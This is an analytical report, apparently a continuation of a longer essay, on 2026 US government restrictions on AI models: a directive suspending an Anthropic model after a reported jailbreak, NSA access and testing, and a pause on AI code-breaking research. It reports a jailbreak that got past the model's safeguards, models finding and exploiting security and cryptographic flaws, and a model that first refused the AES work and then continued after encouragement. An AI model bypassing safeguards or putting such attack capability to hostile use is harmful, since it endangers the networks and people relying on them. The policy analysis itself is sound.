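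In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, that the flaws found with it were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" every new release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

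After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

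Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. But if these tests were sound, the directive took almost no ability away from attackers, who could get the same results from models that stayed on sale. The directive is easiest to defend as a short precaution, because officials had just learned of one way past the safeguards and could not know how soon someone would find a worse one. A pause of a few days to examine the report would have been easy to justify, but the pause lasted 19 days for most users.

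Some also speculated that the government had singled out Anthropic to punish it for its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department often sends private licensing letters about semiconductor sales to China, but it had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive, and it did not publish the directive or its reasons for issuing it.

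The administration's treatment of OpenAI counts partly against the suspicion that it held a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request, so the administration's worry extended beyond one company. Anthropic was given an order rather than a request, but Politico reported that officials had also asked it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. His resistance would explain the difference without a grudge, though it does not rule one out.

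### The NSA's loss of access

The directive also affected some of the government's own users. Later in June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. They included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses. Their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. Other parts of the NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

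The way the directive was written fits a hurried decision by the Commerce Department better than a plan to reserve the model for American spies. But the order in which officials restored access reflected their priorities. Selected US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while the public and foreign partners were still waiting.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a widely repeated claim about the red teams' work. He said that, according to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". An American official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled security test. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* links the tests to the restrictions, but the Amazon report is a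 better-documented cause.

Even on the official's version, the tests suggest that a state with a great deal of money and expertise had found its secret networks vulnerable to a model that about 150 organisations could use. A government that learned this would want to slow the model's spread for defensive reasons alone. It would also have learned how useful the model could be against other states' networks, which are unlikely to be much better protected.

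### The August testing framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by the deadline at the start of August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration had no plans to publish it, which one critic called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

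The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this because they could be competing against firms that had early access to the strongest models, without knowing how those firms had qualified. Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

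Officials have good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a published test can show attackers which abilities the government finds most alarming, and developers might train a model to pass it without making the model safer. But this does not explain withholding the rules for choosing partners or the length of a review. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

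Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "We want access to all the models" and that the agency would make use of that access, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He was talking about using the models as well as testing them. A separate presidential directive from June had told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would check that the agency's use of the models complied with surveillance law.

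The framework did not cover open-weight models, as the White House had told developers that month. Holding back a model for 30 days works only if its developer controls access afterwards, so excluding open models makes some sense. But it also leaves a large gap, because the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months. The reviews could therefore give defenders only a short head start over attackers.

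### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a public accord on AI safety with six technology leaders, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. The text said it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

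The accord dealt with how companies govern themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and the announcement gave the impression that the government was leaving release decisions to the companies.

### Models rejected in secret

On 6 December Axios reported that the administration had also "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, sometimes slowing them down. Axios compared the practice to a secret regulatory regime. interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the article. The article is mainly about the administration's request that companies pause work on AI code-breaking, but the passage on rejected models is not limited to that work.

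Axios did not name the models, say how many there were or explain what "rejected" meant. They may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government pulled back in June, and GPT-5.6, whose general release it persuaded OpenAI to delay. But those three cases were in the newspapers within days, so they do not account for a practice that Axios described as hidden.

The report also leaves a legal question open, because the June order did not authorise anyone to require approval for a new model. Officials could have relied on requests, which a company with federal contracts might find hard to refuse, as satellite operators found during the Iran war. They could also have sent more private export letters like the one Anthropic received. That letter became public in June because Anthropic had to explain why a widely used product had disappeared. A letter blocking an unreleased model could have stayed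 private, because nobody would have noticed that the model was missing.

Axios approved of the cooperation, calling it "smart, proactive thinking", and argued that only the NSA had the skills and staff to test the strongest models. That may be true, and a company might share bad news more freely with an agency that keeps secrets. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA rejected models that were dangerous to the public, models that would have exposed its methods, or models it wanted to use first.

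### The limits under the five tests

Anthropic's original decision to gate Mythos was a company's choice, so the five tests apply to what the government did afterwards.

The government was interested in its own access from the start. The White House objected to new Glasswing partners partly to protect computing power for federal users. From June the NSA's director decided which models counted as dangerous, while the agency was trying to obtain as many of them as it could. That puts the NSA in the bootlegger's position of standing to gain from a restriction justified by safety. However, no evidence shows that the NSA asked for the 12 June directive, and the agency was among those that lost out from it.

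Under the June order, the government can get a covered model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. This state exemption also extends to agencies that protect the public, since CISA and the Treasury helped design the framework and the order was also meant to get models to hospitals and utilities. In practice, the intelligence agency got access first and the civilian agency had to catch up.

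The timing of the June directive fits the stated reason fairly well. Commerce acted soon after officials heard of the jailbreak and withdrew the controls once Anthropic had blocked it. But equally capable tools for the same task were on sale throughout, which weakens that explanation. Commerce could also have taken narrower measures, such as limiting the licence requirement to users in China, Russia and similar countries, or allowing Anthropic a few days to fix the filter before shutting off the model. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish a technical threshold that applied to every developer.

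On this evidence, the June order and directive were mixed-motive controls. The danger from hacking-capable models was real, as tests on the government's own networks appear to confirm, and officials said openly that they wanted the same models for intelligence work. The August framework also counts as mixed-motive for now, but there is less public evidence because the White House has withheld the documents that would show how officials weighed the two aims.

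The secret rejections do not yet fit any of the three kinds. The government gave no false reason for them because it did not disclose them, as with the flaw behind EternalBlue. But the rejections contrast more sharply with its public statements, because the president had signed an order disclaiming mandatory approval and then praised companies for policing themselves. To classify the rejections, outsiders would need to know at least which abilities led officials to object and whether the NSA kept using the models that nobody else could have.

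## AI code-breaking and the NSA's request to pause research, July to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm by finding flaws that were mostly programming mistakes, which a software company can patch. By the summer it was also finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which usually require a new algorithm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later paused such research at the NSA's request. On 2 December the agency warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption now in use, but it did not say which kinds.

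### What Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two results on 28 July. The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that it is talking to the real website. The site signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme entered in a NIST competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures built on mathematics thought to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today, though nobody has built one. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

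Its security depends on a puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. To recover the private key, an attacker has to find the rotation that turns one grid into another. The attack developed as follows:

1. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible. A symmetry is a movement that leaves the grid looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a flat square grid. They had not settled whether an attacker could find a useful one in HAWK's grid.
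2. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, but a second found a suitable symmetry and a way to exploit it.
3. The symmetry leaves the attacker far fewer possibilities to search. For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or by a factor of about 67 million.

Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. But its designers would have to double the key size to restore the security they had promised, and the scheme would then lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to change anything.

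The second result concerned AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with a 128-bit key. Mythos attacked a shortened version with seven rounds, which cryptographers study to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The attacker builds a huge table of intermediate results and looks for matches in it. At one stage, the best earlier method had to try 256 different values. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

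Even so, nobody could carry out the attack. The attacker would have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher.

Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the researcher who supervised it was not a lattice expert. Mythos at first refused to try attacking AES, on the grounds that the world's most-studied cipher had no easily found weaknesses. After a few encouraging messages, it worked on the problem for days with little help. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. Someone with a model this good would therefore need money and patience more than training in cryptography.

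The HAWK attack helped defenders, because NIST runs these competitions to expose weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. Attackers gain more when a model breaks an algorithm that is already in use. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach everyday products. An attacker could exploit the broken algorithm in the meantime. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences.

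### The weaknesses that nobody has described

A version of that problem had probably already arisen. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models "in recent months", had each discovered that some cryptographic methods in use on the internet are weaker than people had thought. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods, give exact dates or say whether both had found the same weaknesses.

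Christopher Soghoian, an independent expert on privacy and computer security, collected clues from others in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken.

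Schneier added that cryptographers, unlike most people, often call a system "broken" when an attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. This may reconcile his source's claim with the Axios article that interstice reposted, which reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the same one-way multiplication as Dual_EC, and a shortcut for reversing it could let an eavesdropper calculate private keys from public ones.

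Many people confused these unpublished weaknesses, which concern encryption already in use, with a theoretical attack on structured lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. Structured lattices are the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum encryption standards that governments want people to adopt. The attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than anyone can foresee, so it threatens nothing in use. But Anthropic said the attack lowered the company's "long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

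### From private reports to a public warning

The secret lasted for months and then came out within a week:

1. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI, the civilian testing centre, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption.
2. The administration asked them to pause. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November. OpenAI paused at an unknown date.
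3. On 30 November The Information reported OpenAI's pause.
4. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day it issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call.
5. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused because the NSA had asked them to.
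6. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses.
7. On 6 December Axios described the private talks, and Reuters reported that the NSA was considering formal restrictions.

In the joint statement published by the NSA, the agencies wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In its own announcement, the NSA warned more urgently that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they could (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

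The NSA addressed its guidance mainly to the operators of classified and military networks and their contractors. The agency told them to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government had not approved for those networks, including some widely used to protect websites and software updates. It did not say anyone had broken these methods. For systems that could not yet change, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

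An executive order in June had already given agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole transition. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

### What is in force and what the NSA has only proposed

The details of the NSA's plans come from two anonymous sources in the Reuters report, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Some accounts have run the existing pause and the proposed rules together. Two measures are already in force:

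- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Nobody has made public any order or law that requires them to. Axios was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters' sources said that all three had.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, both commercial and internal, so that the models will not help anyone to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

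The NSA has shared three further ideas with the companies, but they remain proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would have to limit how far commercial users could search cryptographic algorithms for weaknesses.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Soghoian writes that the NSA has already "shut down" the research. That describes the effect, but the sources spoke of a request, which the companies may have found hard to refuse.

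The proposed rules could allow more research than the pause, since clearances and a first look make sense only if some research continues. But they would go much further than the voluntary review of papers that American cryptographers accepted in 1980, because people without a clearance could not do the work at all. Governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science. AI companies also employ many foreign experts, who would have to be exempted or excluded. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

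### The argument for buying time

On the more favourable reading, the pause protects the public while engineers replace the weak encryption, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. Axios reported that some intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' research and use it to break encryption itself. The companies handle their own security, and a description of a mathematical shortcut is much easier to copy than a large AI model.

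Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's role. In a podcast interview on 6 December, he called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said that the government had correctly decided to settle "who sees what when". In a longer extract in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that harmless research is hard to separate from dangerous research because people who design a new algorithm must look for ways to attack it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms that everyone still uses.

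The time gained by the pause depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated it at between a few months and a year or two. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. If that is right for cryptography, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has already used up most of its lead. Nic Carter, an investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected Chinese open-weight models to make the discoveries six to nine months later, and doubted that their developers would warn anyone.

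None of these estimates comes close to covering the government's own transition, which runs to 2035. A one-year delay could still help organisations that move quickly, as OpenAI and Anthropic intend to, but it would do little for a hospital or factory whose equipment has encryption built into the hardware.

The pause also has a downside for defenders, as Mowshowitz points out. While the leading companies pause this research, defenders don't learn which algorithms will fail next or how badly. The models keep improving in the meantime, so many weaknesses could emerge at once when someone resumes the work. Mowshowitz still supports letting the government decide, because he thinks it is best equipped to do so.

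### The argument against letting the NSA decide

The less favourable reading is that the request served the NSA's own interest in weaknesses that few others know about. Under the proposed rules, the NSA would learn of each discovery first and help decide who else could study the subject. In September, three months before the warning, the AI Frontiers article *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* noted that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such breaks to themselves. It predicted that a company that broke public-key encryption might have to swear secrecy too.

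Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If they have always existed, somebody may have found them before the AI companies did, and the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. The public has no detailed account of what American code-breakers have achieved since the Second World War. There are precedents for keeping such discoveries secret for years. IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for well over a decade, and government cryptologists found public-key methods several years before academics did.

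The best public evidence on this question comes from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times*, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed the centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, the NSA's closest partner. His remark makes prior knowledge somewhat less likely. But he could have meant new to the public, and an official who knew of an older secret discovery could hardly have admitted it.

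Soghoian also criticises the silence of NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards. Late on 3 December, NIST (2026) posted a short statement in which it expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, urged organisations to speed up their transition, and promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring older algorithms, which it did not name. Soghoian observes that NIST referred only to the research that Anthropic had reported, apparently the published work on lattices, when it expressed this confidence, and did not seem to cover the private disclosures. The companies' statement two days later partly filled that gap.

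Academic cryptographers who might have explained the findings have mostly stayed quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. The NSA has therefore become the most useful source of technical information, although much of the field distrusts it, with good reason after Dual_EC. Soghoian wants officials to brief more cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST to speak for the government. He worries that frightened organisations will otherwise rush to replace their encryption and bring down important systems.

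Withholding the algorithms' names did not prevent alarm, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning. But rival researchers would have learned where to look if the algorithms had been named, and knowing that a weakness exists is a large part of finding it. They already had a strong hint, because the guidance listed what operators should remove.

### Goldwasser's distinction

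Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that researchers should delay disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she opposed slowing down the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an algorithm because many experts have publicly tried and failed to break it. She also argued that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories", so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

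Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* noted beside the essay, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health. Events still give her central claim some support, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months and the HAWK attack cost no more than a modest research grant. Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades and can in practice do it again. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because a restriction can work for a year among three companies and still fail over ten years among all competent laboratories.

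The companies seem to lean towards Goldwasser's view. Their statement cited her essay for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. When they issued the statement, their own research was on hold at the government's request, and they had worked closely with officials in discussing the disclosure of the findings it covered. Reuters took the wording as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

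### What the warning reveals about motive

An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would not have issued the 2 December warning, which encouraged everyone, including the governments and companies that the NSA spies on, to adopt encryption that the newly found weaknesses do not affect. Axios reported that the NSA issued it sooner than even the companies had expected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare". By contrast, the NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw that its EternalBlue tool exploited only after losing control of the tool.

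The warning is therefore strong evidence against a purely self-serving motive, though the NSA may have given up less by issuing it than it seems. At least three companies already knew that AI was making rapid progress against encryption, and reporters were beginning to find out, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping the secret for long. The agency is also responsible for protecting American military and classified networks, which would become vulnerable if China made the same discovery.

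New encryption protects only new messages. Anyone who has recorded traffic encrypted with the old methods could still decrypt it if a practical attack emerges. The NSA described storing traffic to decrypt later as something adversaries do, but other intelligence agencies, and the NSA itself, probably do it too. An agency that warned the public but kept control of the attack could lose some future intelligence and still gain access to years of stored messages. There is no public evidence that the NSA has such an attack or plans to use one this way.

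### A provisional verdict

The public still does not know which algorithms are weak, how much an attack would cost, or whether the NSA had found the weaknesses earlier. It is also unclear whether any process exists for deciding when the companies may publish, or whether the agency's own code-breakers have paused, though nothing suggests they have.

On the first two tests, the pause looks like a rule that serves the NSA, which asked for it and, under the proposals, would be first to see whatever the companies found. The NSA, which intercepts messages, is effectively exempt, while NIST, which has to repair the standards, has no comparable role in the proposals Reuters described. The third test cannot be applied yet because no internal papers are public. The government has not publicly explained the pause, and the public learned of the fear of Chinese theft from unnamed officials.

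The timing so far supports the safety reason, since the NSA made its request after the companies reported real progress, and the warning followed within weeks. A better test will be whether the restrictions end once a foreign laboratory publishes the same weaknesses or most important systems have moved to post-quantum encryption. If the restrictions remain after that, safety will no longer explain them.

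The companies could have taken narrower measures than a pause. They could have kept their findings secret, as Goldwasser recommends, and continued the research on isolated computers with a few vetted staff. They could also have kept testing proposed schemes such as HAWK, which nobody depends on yet. Altman's point that attacks can carry over to older algorithms weakens the second option, and the fear of theft weakens both, but neither objection clearly justifies stopping all the work for months.

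For now, the pause is best classed as a mixed-motive control, because the danger is real and the NSA's interest in other people's encryption is publicly known. This classification is less certain than that of the June order on hacking-capable models, because the public learned of the pause from reporters rather than the government. It would change to a concealed-motive control if records showed that the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years and asked the companies to stop so it could keep using them.

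## How often the safety reason hid a state interest

Officials demonstrably hid a state interest behind a safety reason in two of fifteen restrictions: the 56-bit encryption key and the Dual_EC random number generator. The count rises to nine if it includes every restriction that gave the state a benefit officials had not disclosed. Neither figure shows how often governments in general do this, because nobody has a full list of restrictions to count from.

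### The fifteen cases

Each case is one policy under which a government limited a technology or research on it, or asked companies to do so. A policy counts once, however many orders officials issued under it. The count excludes companies' own choices, such as Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. It also excludes the Pentagon's purchase of Ikonos images, which was a commercial contract, and the suspension of Ukraine's access to images, which was a bargaining tactic.

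| Restriction | Stated reason | State exemption | Best evidence of motive | Kind of control | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit key, 1977 | Protecting civilian data | NSA kept stronger ciphers | Declassified NSA history | Concealed-motive | New standard approved in 2001 |
| Limits on cryptography research, 1977–81 | Protecting signals intelligence | NSA's own research continued | NSA director's 1979 speech | Openly military | Gave way to voluntary review |
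| 10-metre satellite limit, 1978 | None; the limit was secret | Spy satellites | Dropped after foreign sales began | Unclear | Dropped in 1988 |
| Selective Availability, 1990 | Denying enemies accurate GPS | Military receivers removed the error | 1981 public notice | Openly military | Switched off in 2000 |
| Encryption export limits, 1990s | Crime, terrorism and intelligence | Government's own encryption unaffected | Pentagon memos, testimony to Congress | Mixed-motive | Largely lifted in 2000 |
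| Satellite licence limits, from 1992 | National security, protecting Israel | Government satellites | Text of the law and the 1994 policy | Openly military | Loosened in 2020 |
| Key escrow, 1993 | Keeping wiretaps useful | Government could obtain the keys | FBI briefing, Pentagon memos | Mixed-motive, nearly concealed | Abandoned by late 1999 |
| Dual_EC, 2006 | Secure random numbers | Only the holder of a secret number could exploit it | Leaked NSA memos | Concealed-motive | Withdrawn in 2014 |
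| Withheld software flaws, reviewed from 2010 | None until 2014, then intelligence and policing | Agencies use the flaws | Published 2017 charter | Mixed-motive since 2014 | Continues |
| Export controls on hacking tools, 2013 | Protecting dissidents and international security | Agencies could still buy the tools | Public drafts and revisions | Mixed-motive | Narrowed in 2017 |
| British order to Apple, 2025 | Terrorism, child abuse, organised crime | Government's own communications unaffected | The 2016 Act | Mixed-motive | Narrowed; still in court |
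| Iran war image limits, 2026 | Safety of troops and civilians | Government still saw the images | Size and timing of the limits | Openly military, provisionally | Partly lifted from July |
| Order and directive on AI hacking, June 2026 | Keeping hacking tools from hostile users | Up to 30 days' early access | Text of the order | Mixed-motive | Directive withdrawn; order stands |
| AI models rejected in secret, 2026 | None | Unknown | Press report | Unclear | Unknown |
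| Pause on AI code-breaking research, 2026 | Fear of theft, from unnamed officials | No sign that the NSA paused | Press reports, the NSA's warning | Mixed-motive, provisionally | Continues |

Under the strict definition, a control counts only if its motive was concealed and documents prove the concealment. Only the 56-bit key and Dual_EC qualify. Key escrow narrowly misses because the documents released so far do not show how much the NSA's interest in foreign messages shaped it.

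Both strict cases were technical standards. Their users thought they were getting protection and were unaware of any restriction. None of the fifteen cases fits the more familiar pattern, in which a government openly bans something on safety grounds and its own papers later show that safety was an excuse. One possible reason is that people can see a ban and fight it, while a weakness inside a standard can go unnoticed for years.

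The loose definition asks only whether the state gained something that officials left out of their public explanation when the measure began. This adds seven cases:

- Officials at first kept four of the measures secret: the 10-metre satellite limit, the withheld software flaws, the order to Apple and the rejected AI models.
- The public description of key escrow left out intelligence agencies.
- The Iran war limits also made it harder for the public to see damage to American bases.
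- The pause on code-breaking research could leave the NSA with weaknesses that few others know about.

The share therefore rises from 13 per cent to 60 per cent, though some of the added cases are debatable. Nobody has shown that officials wanted the image limits in order to hide damage. On the other hand, the secrecy order against George Davida gave no reason, so a harsher judge could add the research limits and reach ten. The list includes only cases in which the state gained an advantage, so counting every case where it benefited at all would give fifteen out of fifteen.

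### Why the count is not a frequency

Eight of the fifteen measures date from 2006 or earlier, including both strict cases. The absence of strict cases among the seven later measures is weak evidence that governments have become more honest, because documents take a long time to appear. They took almost four decades for the 56-bit key and seven years for Dual_EC, even with a leak.

The count is also skewed toward well-known cases. Historians write about key escrow largely because it failed after a public fight. A successful pretext would probably look like an ordinary safety rule, so nobody would write about it. Suppose a hypothetical government imposes 1,000 restrictions, of which 50 are pretexts. Ten of the pretexts come to light, and historians study them along with ten genuine safety restrictions that caused a dispute. Their readers would conclude that half of all restrictions are pretexts,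 when the true figure is 5 per cent. If all 50 pretexts had stayed hidden, those readers would have found none. The real record probably reflects both overcounting and undercounting, and nobody knows which is larger.

Governments do not publish a complete list of technology restrictions, which would make it easier to tell how often a safety reason hid a state interest. In 1997 a commission created by Congress and led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* pointed out that with secrecy, unlike other regulation, "the public cannot know the extent or the content".

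### Invention secrecy orders

The US government does publish totals for one kind of restriction, the secrecy order. A 1951 law lets it forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, as it did with Davida. The Commissioner for Patents must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency considers disclosure "detrimental to national security", according to a Federal Register notice (2025). Officials can renew an order every year without limit.

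At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A patent attorney's video, Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026), gives a later total of 6,543 but no source. Both totals are higher than the 6,149 at the end of 1958, during the Cold War.

The published figures do not show how many of these orders cover private inventions. They count only new orders against private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders. There were 76 in the five fiscal years to 2024, about one in nine of the 674 new orders. The yearly number fell from 29 in 2021 to one in 2022, and it was zero in 2024, although that year had by far the most new orders. In 2018 private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018).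 Most orders apply to inventions that the government helped develop, according to the Federation's *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016).

Most of the inventions seem to have military uses, but the government has not released the criteria it applies. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. One order that officials have since lifted covered a "rocket engine chamber with layered internal wall channels", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

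Few of these secrecy orders involve cryptography. The NSA sponsored two of the 674 new orders. In 1980 its director, Admiral Inman, testified that the agency had seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The encryption disputes that histories of the subject focus on are therefore not typical of what the government keeps secret.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. It also described an order that the government imposed in 1963 on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used on the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the order stayed in force until February 1975. Nothing suggests a hidden motive for the delay, which was more likely due to inertia.

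Adding all 6,471 orders to the fifteen cases would cut the strict share from 13 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but that figure would mean very little because an order on one rocket part is not comparable to an encryption standard that banks used around the world. The 1951 law also openly gives national security as its reason, so these orders rarely raise the question of a false safety claim. They still show how many restrictions exist that hardly anyone hears about.

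### What studies of official secrecy found

Studies of government secrecy suggest that officials often classify things out of habit. When officials classify their reasons for a restriction, however, critics may suspect that the reasons were discreditable.

The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* collected estimates of how much material the government classified needlessly. The office that oversaw classification estimated that 1 to 10 per cent of classified documents fell into this category. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. The commission did not choose between these figures and warned that trying to count precisely might be futile. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress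 that the commission had given McDaniel's estimate far more credence, but the commission's chapter on classification does not support this.

Blanton, whose organisation obtains and publishes declassified records, also cited an appeals panel that had overruled agencies more than 70 per cent of the time. The figure is good evidence that agencies often withhold too much, but it overstates how often, because people choose which refusals to appeal and presumably pick the ones they expect to win.

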